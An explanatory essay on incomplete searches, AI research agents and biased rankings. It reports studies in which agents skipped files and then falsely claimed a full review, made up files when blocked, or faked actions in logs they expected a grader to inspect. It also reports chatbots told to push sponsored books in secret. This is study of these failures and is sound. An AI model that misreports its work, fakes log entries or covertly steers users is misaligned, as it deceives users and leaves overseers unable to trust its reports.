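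Stopping on the first page can make sense for a person, but it is harder to justify for an agent, which can look through the other 87 much faster. However, the shops in *CAVEAT* also try to steer the agent, and agents may search more thoroughly when nobody tries to steer them.

According to *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), an agent investigating a scientific question tended to accept the first explanation that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass. Changing its instructions changed where it started looking, but it still decided when to stop. It searched further when a separate program could refuse to let it stop. In one case, the extra work didn't change the answer but gave the user a better reason to believe it.

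Users might hope to get the same effect by asking the agent to review its own report. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models on 50 research tasks, each with detailed criteria for a good report written by experts. The models revised their first report either without outside comment or after receiving feedback on gaps in their research, such as a neglected topic or the wrong kind of source.

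| Model | Score of first report | Change after reviewing its own work | Change after outside feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | +2.4 | +15.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | +0.1 | +11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | −0.5 | +8.2 |

When the agents reviewed their own work, they ran more searches and consulted more sources, but they didn't focus on the gaps. They also rewrote the whole report each time, and the new versions failed 13 to 16 percent of the criteria that earlier versions had met. Two of the three models are old, and newer ones may be better at finding their own gaps. The outside feedback was unusually well informed, because a program derived it from the experts' criteria. Someone who uses an agent because they don't know the subject can't easily give feedback like that.

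Developers can instead build checks into the agent. Before searching, the system in *Don't Stop Early* (2026) defines what counts as enough evidence for each step, then searches until it has that evidence. *DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) adds a program that can block a conclusion if the evidence is thin and undo it if later evidence contradicts it. This reduced premature conclusions by 59.1 percent but raised the share of expected findings in the reports by only 3.6 percentage points, so an agent can evidently avoid concluding too early and still miss relevant findings.

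### Reports of reading that did not happen

Nobody knows how many relevant pages an agent missed on the web, but when it searches a folder of files, researchers can see exactly which files it opened and compare that with what it told the user. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test that makes this comparison.

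The test has five tasks, each with a folder of files to review and a short report to write:

| Task | Files to review | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Assess the security of a company's computing infrastructure | 100 | 1 |
| Decide whether payment software is ready for release | 221 | 4 |
| Check a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
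| Plan a software team's next round of work from its backlog | 519 | 3 |

The agents were technically able to read every file. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The largest folder would have filled 76 percent of the smallest context window among the eight commercial models, and the other four would each have filled 27 percent or less. The instructions asked the agents to describe how they had approached the review and did not pressure them to hide anything.

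Smyth and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. They used the log of each run to determine which files the agent had opened. Their criterion was lenient: a file counted as opened if the agent saw a single line that appeared in no other file, even in keyword search results. For runs that missed at least one file, they used the language model Claude Opus 4.8 to judge from the agent's final message and report whether the agent had falsely claimed a full review, disclosed the gap, or done neither.

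Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of runs. They misled the user in 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, falsely claiming a full review in 52.8 percent and failing to disclose the unopened files in 27.5 percent. The rates varied considerably by model.

| Model | Runs with unopened files | Of these: falsely claimed a full review | Did not disclose the gap | Disclosed the gap |
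|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
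| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |

Some of the false claims were blatant. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Other reports were misleading without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payment software. This was true, but an agent can compile a file without reading it, and this one had not opened 85 of the files. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so users could not tell from the claim how much was left unread.

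Agents that skipped files missed more of the planted defects. Those that opened every file missed 32.4 percent, compared with 42 percent for agents that skipped files and didn't mention the gap, 58.2 percent for those that falsely claimed a full review, and 76.8 percent for those that disclosed the gap. The last figure is highest partly because many of those runs were on the proofs, where the defects were hard to spot. Users can therefore treat a disclosed gap as a warning that defects may remain, but not as a sign of a better review.

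Agents that opened every file also missed defects. In 17.8 percent of the runs where an agent opened every file, it saw less than half of the lines. Even when an agent had seen all the lines that revealed a defect, it reported the defect only 83.2 percent of the time. Some agents approved a faulty proof after restating the bad step in its correct form, a mistake that a log of opened files would not show. They had apparently written down the familiar argument without checking the one in the file.

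Some agents can divide the reading among subagents, which are other agents that each do part of the work and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of this in another 1,200 runs with six of the models, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the rest.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
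| Runs with unopened files | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Incomplete runs that misled the user | 80.7% | 93.8% |

With subagents, misleading reports fell from 46 to about 31 percent of all 600 runs. Subagents look less honest in the last row because it counts only incomplete runs, and there were far fewer of those with subagents. Users are therefore better off with subagents, although the agent is less likely to warn them when a run is incomplete.

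The test's design limits how far these rates apply. It has only five tasks, and Smyth and colleagues made them demanding because simpler collections didn't reliably bring out the behavior. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models. The judge was a Claude model. It gave the same verdict in all eight repeated trials for 91 percent of the incomplete runs, but this shows only that it was consistent. The agents reviewed files in a folder, so the test doesn't measure how often research agents misdescribe a web search.

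Overclaiming may appear less common in everyday use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2 percent of 8,600 real coding sessions. That figure counts only severe cases and includes sessions of every kind, so it doesn't contradict the much higher rates in OverclaimBench. OverclaimBench is probably the better guide for someone who asks an agent to review hundreds of documents, because its tasks are more like theirs.

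Nothing in OverclaimBench prevented the agents from finishing, but *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 models on tasks with obstacles such as missing files. The agents typically guessed results, used other sources in place of ones they couldn't reach, or made up files. Instructions not to do so reduced this behavior only slightly.

One possible cause is that training rewards reports that look complete. If a grader sees only the final report, an agent that mentions a gap may score lower than one that hides it. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation. OpenAI has trained models to report failure on impossible tasks, but the three GPT-5.6 models, which came later, still misled the user in 93.6 percent of their incomplete runs.

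The tested models date from mid-2026, and newer ones may behave differently. Stronger models within the Claude and GPT families were no more open about their gaps than weaker ones, so greater ability alone seems unlikely to solve the problem.

### What citations let a user check

A citation lets the historian open an article and see whether it supports the sentence in the report. This gives the user real oversight of the documents the agent chose to rely on, but checking can be a lot of work, and it often turns up errors. Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences written by each agent in the three systems and compared them with the material that agent had received. The orchestrators, which produce the final reports, made mistakes in 17, 31 and 93 percent of their sampled sentences. The system with the 93 percent error rate runs on a much smaller model.

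The mistakes fall into four types:

- The sentence says something that the agent's material does not support.
- The sentence relies on a note that had no citation.
- The sentence has no citation, although the agent had one to give.
- The sentence has a citation, but the cited source supports only part of it.

Agents that summarized one document at a time had error rates between 0.9 and 14.9 percent. In one system, the search agent wrote a single summary of all the documents from a search, and its error rate was 62 percent. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone, because facts and citations can get lost each time one agent passes its notes to another. Human annotators who classified 50 of the sentences agreed with the automatic method on 76 percent of them, so the exact rates are uncertain.

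Researchers use "citation recall" to mean the share of a report's claims that its cited sources support. The name is misleading for a user who wants to know what the agent missed, because the measure is not recall in the usual sense, the share of relevant documents that a search finds. A report with one claim, supported by the one article it cites, has a citation recall of 100 percent even if the agent missed 199 other useful articles.

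Users can learn little about missing documents from an agent's citations, even if the citations are all correct, and the same is true of a list of good search results. An agent that cites 15 articles may have read 15 or 500, and it may have opened an article that contradicts the report and left it out.

Claims about absence depend on the search behind them, as in Wilson's bibliography example. If the agent writes that no newspaper reported a warning before the flood, the historian needs to know which newspapers it searched, for which dates and with which search terms.

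The log of the agent's actions contains much of this information. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 800 runs in which agents took a scientific project from first idea to finished paper. Many failures were not visible in the agent's paper. For example, an agent might describe a method that, according to its log, it never ran. On 50 runs that experts had examined, a language model that read only the transcript caught 63.5 percent of the kinds of failure the experts had found. An agent that could also inspect the logs, code and data caught 80.7 percent, but it also had more detailed instructions.

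Outsiders often don't get the records or settings they would need to reproduce an AI agent's run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83 percent of the systems, but had released these records or settings for only 38 percent.

### What an honest coverage statement contains

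An agent can tell the user how much of the material it examined, and some agents in OverclaimBench did this well. In one run on the proofs, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 line by line: all 29 in one folder, 40 of 153 in another and 5 of 58 in the third. It called the 113 unread proofs in the second folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you". The log showed that it had opened all 74. It found two of the three faulty proofs, and a user who read its statement would have known where to look for more.

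For a search, a coverage statement also has to explain how the agent found its documents. A good one for the historian might read:

> I sent six requests to the newspaper archive, using the words "flood", "high water" and "burst its banks". They returned 310 different articles. I opened 60, and read 45 of those in full and the first page of the other 15. I skipped 238 because their headlines named other rivers, and 12 because the scans would not load. I did not search letters or council minutes. My report cites 14 articles. Two that I read but did not cite give a different date for the flood.

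The historian can act on nearly every sentence of this, for instance by suggesting another word for the flood, trying the 12 broken scans or reading the two articles that disagree. If the agent had written only "I conducted a comprehensive search", the historian would not know what to check or try next.

The log can confirm some parts of such a statement but not others:

| Part of the statement | What the log can confirm | What the log cannot show |
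|---|---|---|
| Where the agent searched and with which words | Every request and the results it returned | Which other requests would have found more |
| What it opened and how much it read | The text that reached the model | Whether the model checked that text carefully |
| What it skipped | The results that it never opened | Whether any of them were relevant |
| Why it skipped them | A failed download or an exhausted budget | Whether a stated judgment was the actual reason |
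| What it read but left out | The opened documents that the report does not cite | Whether they would have changed the conclusion |

Software can compile the counts directly from the log, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. The agent then only has to give the reasons. Smyth and colleagues counted opened files this way, without using a language model to judge. This seems safer than just asking for a statement, since they asked every agent to describe its approach and most of those with gaps still misled the user.

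The agent must also be unable to alter the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into a hacking incident in which some AI agents expected a grader to inspect their records. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked actions.

Even an accurate log omits documents that no request returned. If the folder is fixed, the user can run an elusion test on the unopened files. In the run on the proofs, the agent never opened 153 of the 240 files, by the study's measure. If a mathematician checked 30 of those at random and found no errors, they could be 95 percent confident that at most 13 of the 153 were faulty. The historian could do the same with the 238 articles that the agent skipped because of their headlines. But those don't include articles that none of the six requests matched, so the historian would also need to sample the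 rest of the archive.

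## When the party that selects the documents has aims of its own

Most of the omissions described so far could be accidents, such as when an index goes out of date, a searcher chooses the wrong word or an AI agent stops too early. But the company that runs a search system may earn more when people see some documents and not others. It then has a reason to leave out documents that would send users elsewhere, and these omissions won't even out over many searches.

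### How accurate documents can mislead

Suppose the company that owned the dam above the town now runs the newspaper archive the historian uses. Of the 200 useful articles about the flood, 60 blame the dam. The archive's search page shows ten articles, all from the other 140. Every one is accurate and useful, so precision is 100 percent. Recall is 5 percent, as it would be for any ten useful articles. The historian checks all ten against other records, finds no errors, and writes that nobody blamed the dam.

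Ten articles drawn at random from the 200 would include none of the 60 only about 2.6 percent of the time. Someone who sampled the rest of the archive could therefore discover the bias, but only by noting the position of each missed article. An ordinary elusion test only counts the relevant documents.

Advertising is the most familiar reason to favor some documents. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (Rothschild, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) describes traditional search as a setting where businesses compete for a high place on a list that the user can see. When an AI agent chooses for the user, the user may never see the list, and businesses have a reason to influence how the agent decides.

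A company may also favor its own services. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its price-comparison service a prominent place in search results while demoting rival services. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

A selection can also be one-sided because it pleases the user. In *Control Search Rankings, Control the World*, Coghlan, Chia and colleagues (2025) compare search engines to people in different jobs. A "Customer Servant" returns only what the user asks for. A "Librarian" also considers what the user seems to want, and so may recommend more conspiracy theories to someone who likes them. If people return to a service because they enjoy its results, the company profits from showing them agreeable sources even when no advertiser pays it to.

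### A model of delegation with costly checks

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party acts for another but has different interests and knows things the other can't see. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) works out how well a user can do in this position. The party that selects the documents is called the adviser here, to avoid confusion with AI agents.

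There are $n$ documents, and document $i$ is worth $X_i$ to the user. The adviser knows these values but may prefer different documents from the user, such as sponsored ones, and may lie. The user knows only how likely each value is, and can learn the actual value by reading the document, which takes effort $c_i$. Before hearing from the adviser, the user commits to a rule about what to read and what to accept. The user's payoff is the value of the chosen document minus the total effort spent reading.

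Two simple rules are enough for the main result:

- **Choose unread.** Take the document with the highest average value. The payoff is $a = \max_i \mathbb{E}[X_i]$.
- **Check one proposal.** Ask the adviser for one document and read it. Accept it if its value minus the reading cost is at least $\tau$, and otherwise take nothing.

Let $Z_i$ be the larger of $X_i - c_i$ and 0, and let $b = \mathbb{E}[\max_i Z_i]$. The user would get $b$ on average from a perfectly loyal adviser whose proposal they still had to read. With a suitable $\tau$, the user gets at least $b/2$ on average by checking one proposal, whatever the adviser prefers.

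That guarantee comes from earlier work by Jon and Robert Kleinberg. When values vary smoothly, the user can choose $\tau$ so that at least one document reaches it half the time. The user then gets at least $\tau$ half the time, which is worth $\tau/2$ on average. When only one document reaches $\tau$, the adviser has to propose that one, so the user also gets whatever it is worth above $\tau$. For any given document, all the others fall short at least half the time. Therefore

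$$\text{payoff} \ge \frac{\tau}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \mathbb{E}[\max(Z_i - \tau,\ 0)] \ge \frac{\tau}{2} + \frac{b - \tau}{2} = \frac{b}{2}$$

Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee more than $a + b$ against every adviser. Let $R$ be the payoff from the better of the two simple rules. Then $a$ is at most $R$ and $b$ is at most $2R$, so no rule can guarantee more than $3R$. A user who follows the better simple rule therefore gets at least a third of what the best rule could guarantee, or at least half if every document takes the same effort to read. This assumes that consulting the adviser doesn't reduce the user's payoff. If it reduces the payoff by a quarter of $b$, the guaranteed share falls from a third to a quarter.

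For example, suppose each of 100 documents has a 1 percent chance of being useful. A useful document is worth 1, any other is worth 0, and reading one lowers the user's payoff by 0.02. Without an adviser, the user should pick a document without reading it, for a payoff of 0.01 on average, because reading one gains only 0.01 on average. With an adviser, the user accepts a proposed document only after reading it and finding it useful. At least one of the 100 is useful 63 percent of the time, so the average payoff is about 0.62. The adviser can favor one useful document over another, but the user would reject a useless one.

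The adviser may also have a sponsored document to offer, which is always worth 0.5 and which it most wants the user to choose. A loyal adviser would propose this document only when nothing better existed, giving the user a payoff of about 0.80. If the user accepts anything worth 0.5, a self-interested adviser always proposes the sponsored document, and the user's payoff is 0.48. Insisting on a document worth 1 raises the payoff to 0.62, but the user must then be willing to leave with nothing. If the adviser expects the user to settle for the sponsored document in the end, it can report that nothing better exists.

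The guarantee is relative to the payoff of the best rule, not the value of the best document. When reading a document greatly reduces the user's payoff, even the best rule may do badly. Suppose that each of 100 documents has a 1 percent chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing, and that reading one reduces the payoff by 99. The best document is worth about 63 on average, but $a$ is 1 and $b$ is about 0.63, so no rule can guarantee a payoff of more than about 1.6.

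The model also assumes that the user knows how likely each document value is and that the values are independent. Real searchers rarely know these probabilities, and articles about the same flood, for example, tend to be useful or useless together. A search engine can only estimate what a document is worth to the user.

The least realistic assumption for search is that users can judge a document's value by reading it. Checking the proposed document lets a user reject a bad one, but the selection can still mislead them. For example, the historian could read an accurate article that never mentions the dam and rate it highly. They would see that it is one-sided only by comparing it with the articles the archive left out.

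### Why wrongly rejected documents cost a company little

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) examine secret software that makes decisions about people. They treat employers, lenders and public bodies as agents of the public, because these organizations have legal duties, such as not discriminating, and outsiders see only their decisions. Secrecy can protect a useful invention or stop people from gaming the system, but it can also hide careless or biased work.

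One of their examples is two-stage hiring, in which software screens the applicants and people interview those who pass. Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten jobs and 200 of them are suitable. A strict screen passes 100 people, 80 of them suitable, while a lenient one passes 400, 190 of them suitable. Either screen leaves plenty of suitable candidates for ten jobs, but the lenient one requires 300 more interviews. The employer will prefer the strict screen, even though it rejects 120 suitable people instead of 10.

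Overseers may also notice a wrongly accepted person more readily than a wrongly rejected one. The opposite happens with PredPol, a program that predicts crimes. Police departments complain when it misses a crime, but not when it raises a false alarm. According to Cofone and Strandburg, false alarms made up 99.4 to 99.9 percent of its predictions, depending on the crime. In both cases, an organization has little reason to reduce errors that draw no complaints from the people it answers to.

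Users of a search engine see a poor page at the top of the results and may switch to another engine, but they don't notice when a good page is missing. The company that runs the engine therefore has more reason to remove poor results than to recover missing ones, even if it doesn't want to mislead anybody. If the missing page belongs to a competitor, the company may gain from the mistake.

Cofone and Strandburg want organizations to publish their error rates, separated by type of error and by the group affected. Software that is right 90 percent of the time overall may be right 97 percent for one group and 65 percent for another. An organization with a large gap would have to justify it and perhaps disclose more, though the gap would not prove misconduct. Publishing the rates reveals little about how the software works, so it should not help competitors or people trying to manipulate the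 system.

Suppose a search request has 1,000 relevant pages, 200 of them from the search engine's competitors. If the engine misses 60 percent of the competitors' pages and 10 percent of the rest, it misses 20 percent overall, which may not look alarming. An inspector could find the gap by sorting a sample of the missed pages by owner.

But the comparison with hiring is weak. A results page has room for about ten links, so even a perfect engine must leave out most relevant pages, and leaving one out is not in itself an error. Relevance also depends on the reader, while employers can later see how well the people they hired perform. Website owners may notice when they lose visitors, so people outside the company often see wrongful rejections. And a search engine ranking recipes is less obviously acting for the public than a lender deciding who gets credit.

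Gaming is also a bigger problem in search. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) describes how publishers rewrite their pages to rise in the rankings, often by copying whatever is at the top. Cofone and Strandburg argue that a highly accurate measure is usually hard to game, but no search engine has a measure of relevance that accurate. The case for keeping some ranking details secret is therefore stronger for search engines than for many employers.

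### Experiments on biased rankings

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), by Epstein and Robertson, reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Rankings that favored one candidate shifted voting preferences by 20 percent or more. The researchers could also disguise the bias so that people showed no awareness of it.

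These percentages are easy to misread because they measure growth in the number of people who choose the favored side. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, quotes Epstein's public statement that "as many as 80% of voters in some demographic groups" could be shifted. On this measure, an 80 percent increase could mean that a candidate's support rose from 30 to 54 of every 100 voters.

In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) repeated the experiment on topics other than elections, with 1,137 Americans who had no strong opinion beforehand. Participants read a short summary of each side, stated their view and then had up to 15 minutes to use an imitation search engine. For each topic, everyone could reach the same real web pages. One group saw them ordered from most to least favorable to one side, another saw the reverse order, and a control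 group saw the two sides alternate.

On whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, the number of people on the favored side rose from 124 to 155 out of 246, which is 25 percent more supporters, or about 13 percentage points. The increase was 30.9 percent for fracking and 17.8 percent for whether people are born gay. Epstein took part in both studies, so this is not an independent replication. The data on artificial intelligence and fracking also date from March 2016, when people may have read search results differently.

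Noticing the bias does not necessarily protect people. Epstein and Li report that in one of the 2015 experiments, the 8.6 percent who recognized the bias shifted further than the others. But those who noticed may have differed in other ways, such as reading more of the results.

It is less clear that the order itself changes opinions. *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) suggests that it may not. Its exploratory analysis suggested that people instead adopt the majority view among the results they examine. If so, a ranking influences opinions mainly by determining which pages people read, and leaving pages out should influence them at least as much as moving pages down. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) found that the level of bias in the results did not affect how much people's attitudes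 changed. The effect of search results on opinions therefore seems to depend on the setting.

Most experiments last one session, but real searchers may also see similar bias many times. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, published in 2025, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce larger shifts.

### When an AI system writes the answer

An AI system can influence people through its wording as well as its choice of sources. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people imitation results pages about debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and others had none. Compared with no summary, the first kind made attitudes more favorable and the second made them less favorable, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only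 the summaries that stressed harms clearly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top had a smaller effect, and only on attitudes. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, a 2022 study, also suggests that an answer box adds little when the results below it already lean the same way. Biased results alone increased support for the favored candidate by 44.1 percent, and adding a biased answer box raised this to 48.7 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. But people who saw the box opened fewer results, 3.4 on average instead of 4.3.

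A conversation gives an AI system more chances to persuade than a search page does. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers choose an electronic book from a real catalog. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that ranked these books higher. Others talked to one of five leading language models, which either just showed the sponsored books first or actively recommended them.

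The table's last column shows how accurately people could name the sponsored books, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
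| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Giving sponsored books a better position on the search page made almost no difference, as people chose them about as often as the 20 percent expected from random choice. This does not contradict Epstein and Robertson, because someone choosing a novel already has tastes, while an undecided voter may have little to go on besides the ranking. Persuasion had a much larger effect than position, and the drop with labels was small enough to be due to chance.

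It is uncertain how much this harmed anyone. The researchers offered participants a dollar in place of their book, and those persuaded by a chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these books were no worse than the others on average, but real advertisers might pay most to promote products that people would not otherwise choose. The experiment measures what chatbots can do when told to persuade, and does not show what companies currently tell them to do.

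### Comparing systems

A user who suspects one search engine can try another. Nachimovsky and colleagues point out that an AI agent could do this automatically, by sending several versions of a request to several engines and merging the results. If the historian's archive hides the 60 articles about the dam but a university's archive shows them, the difference will be obvious.

Comparing two search systems works only if they have different aims and different sources. Comparing Google with Startpage, for example, could reveal personalization but not a bias in the index they share. Even independent engines may earn money from the same advertisers. Publishers also copy top-ranked pages, which makes documents more alike, so two engines may agree because the alternatives have disappeared. Nachimovsky and colleagues cite evidence that ranking systems built on language models favor text written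 by language models, a bias that several engines could share. If an AI agent merges the results, the user has to trust the agent's selection instead.

### Audits and disclosure rules

Outside researchers can send a search engine many requests and record the results. Epstein and Li argue for permanent monitoring of this kind, because search results vanish quickly and leave no record of what people saw. But only an auditor with access to the index could sample the rejected pages and test whether the engine misses some kinds of pages more than others.

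The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest search engines to assess the risks their services create, pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. The audits check whether companies have met their legal duties, which do not include a minimum recall. The Digital Markets Act forbids the largest technology companies from ranking their own services above competitors' similar services. This rule addresses only one motive for a misleading selection and does not stop an engine from favoring agreeable sources.

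A 2019 EU regulation went further on ranking criteria, requiring search engines to publish a plain description of the main factors in their rankings and the relative importance of each. They could withhold the algorithm and details that would help people manipulate the results. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing most of the regulation because newer laws overlap with it.

A user who knows the criteria still doesn't know which pages are missing. The historian might learn that the archive ranks articles by topic, date and quality without learning that it gave a low quality score to every article about the dam. A description of the criteria can help an auditor more, because the auditor can test the engine against it. Coghlan and colleagues' roles could be used the same way. For example, if a company describes its engine as a Customer Servant, an auditor can ask why it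 demoted pages that matched the request.

Cofone and Strandburg suggest giving different information to different audiences. The public could see error rates, and an oversight body could see ranking details that would be risky to publish. This addresses much of the concern about gaming, but users then have to trust the overseer. The results from labeled books suggest that telling users about a bias may do little to change what they choose. An auditor who can order a company to correct the bias does not need users to resist it.

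### Access to the rejected options

A system could also let users open a list of every document it considered and rejected. Even a list of headlines would show the historian that there were articles about the dam. But a company could still hide a page by removing it from the index, because the page would then never reach the list.

Rothschild and colleagues expect that users with access to such a list will typically choose not to look at it. People delegate a search to save time, and "if each decision requires inspection, the efficiency gains of delegation disappear." Suppose an AI agent saves its user 20 minutes on each purchase, but checking the rejected options takes 25 minutes. A user who checks every purchase would spend less time shopping without the agent.

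The user can check a random sample of the agent's decisions instead of every one. If the agent steers 30 percent of purchases toward a sponsor and the user checks five of the next 100 at random, the chance of catching at least one steered purchase is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83 percent. The checks take about two hours, while the agent saves more than 33 hours. But if the agent steers only 2 percent of purchases, the same five checks have less than a 10 percent chance of catching one. The method also assumes that the user would recognize a steered choice after seeing the alternatives, and that the agent can't tell which decisions the user will check.

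Many people use the same agent, so they don't all have to check it themselves. If 1,000 users each let an auditor examine one randomly chosen purchase, the auditor would expect to find about 20 steered purchases even at the 2 percent rate.

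## When it is reasonable to act on an incomplete search

Most users will act on a search system's results without auditing the system or sampling what it left out. Similarly, a cook trusts an oven thermometer without testing it, and a patient takes a drug without reading the trials. ISKO's *Document retrieval* points out that it seldom makes sense for patients to search the medical literature themselves, though specialists and researchers need to.

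### The case for trusting a process you cannot check

According to reliabilism, a family of theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), whether a belief is justified depends at least partly on how reliable the process behind it is. Someone with good eyesight can know that there is a cup on the table without knowing any optics. Likewise, people could be justified in trusting a search engine if it reliably brings up the documents that matter, even if they don't know how it works.

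People who are required to check first may also be unable to do so. In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy (2026) responds to the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi, who argues that the public can trust experts only if they answer even poor objections, because laypeople can't tell which objections are poor. Levy replies that people who can't judge an objection can't judge the answer to it either. If trust required such checks, nobody could trust experts, and experts could believe little outside their own narrow fields.

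This argument works well for a search on a technical subject. A patient who saw every medical paper that a search engine had rejected, with the reasons, could not tell whether the reasons were good. The argument is weaker for the lawyers who searched STAIRS, because they reliably recognized useful documents but lacked the time to look through the collection.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a process has to be reliable before a person is justified in trusting it. *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others* (Gerken, 2012) discusses a case from the philosopher Frederick Schmitt. A doctor tests a patient for strep throat and reports that the patient certainly has it. In a second version, the doctor only appears to test thoroughly and is really guessing, but the patient can't tell the difference. Schmitt thinks the patient is equally justified in both versions. Sanford Goldberg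 thinks the doctor's reasoning is part of the process behind the patient's belief, so the guess makes the belief unjustified. Gerken defends a middle position, on which the patient may be justified in both versions but lacks knowledge when the doctor guesses.

Two people who get identical results, one from a good search engine and the other from a bad one, are in the same position as the two patients. Whichever philosopher is right, neither person can tell from the results which engine they used.

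### Instruments and informants

A search engine could be more like an instrument, such as a thermometer, or more like an expert, such as a doctor. Dag Elgesem argued in 2008 that it provides a kind of testimony about which documents are most relevant, and Thomas Simpson described it in 2012 as a surrogate expert. Munton (2022), in *Answering machines*, prefers to judge search engines without treating them as experts or witnesses, because search engines differ from people in too many ways. Habgood-Coote, in *Search Engines, White Ignorance, and the Social Epistemology of Technology*, considers whether a search engine is a source of testimony or a device that filters for relevance.

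According to Munton, a search engine has to work out what question the user is asking, then direct the user to pages that help answer it. Someone who types "how to cook eggs" is in effect asking where to find information about cooking eggs, and a good list of results quickly narrows down the possible answers. But an engine can misidentify the user's question and still do well at finding pages that answer the question it settled on. For example, in 2011 the scholar Safiya Noble typed "black girls" while looking for activities for her nieces, and the top results were all pornographic.

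What users can demand of a search company depends on whether its search engine is treated as an informant or an instrument. If it is an informant, its results imply that it has found nothing more relevant, and users can hold the company to that claim. If it is an instrument, the company should measure the engine's errors, as makers of medical tests do. Either way, users need to know how often the search engine misses what they are looking for.

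Users rarely know how reliable a search engine is for their kind of question, and an overall average would not be enough. Suppose an engine finds the decisive document for 95 percent of common questions but only 30 percent of rare ones, and nine questions in ten are common. It succeeds 88.5 percent of the time overall, but someone with a rare question has only a 30 percent chance of success. Philosophers use the term "generality problem" for the difficulty of choosing which category to use when judging reliability. The same search can be described as "using a search engine" or "using a search engine to find an engineer's nickname for a device", and these two categories can differ greatly in reliability.

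Experience does not always show people that a search missed something. A cook eventually replaces a thermometer that reads too low because the cakes burn, but a missing document usually leaves no such sign. Munton adds that people often search because they know little about a topic, which makes it hard for them to notice what is missing. They have better reason to trust a search on questions where they later learn whether the answer was right, such as whether a shop was open when they got there.

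### When silence is evidence

People often stop searching because they think a better document would have turned up by now. Goldberg's 2010 book *Relying on Others* sets out when this reasoning is sound, and *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists his five conditions. The table applies them to the historian, who has found no article about a warning before the flood and concludes that there was none.

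| Condition | What it requires in the historian's case |
|---|---|
| A source exists | A newspaper was reporting on the town at the time |
| Its coverage is reliable | The newspaper would have reported a warning, and the archive would return the article |
| Enough time has passed | The archive has finished adding the issues from that year |
| There has been silence | The historian has found no report of a warning |
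| The person is receptive | The historian would have noticed a report among the results |

Goldberg holds that a true belief is reliable enough to count as knowledge if it meets all five conditions. An empty search result meets only the fourth, so the historian needs separate evidence that the other four are met.

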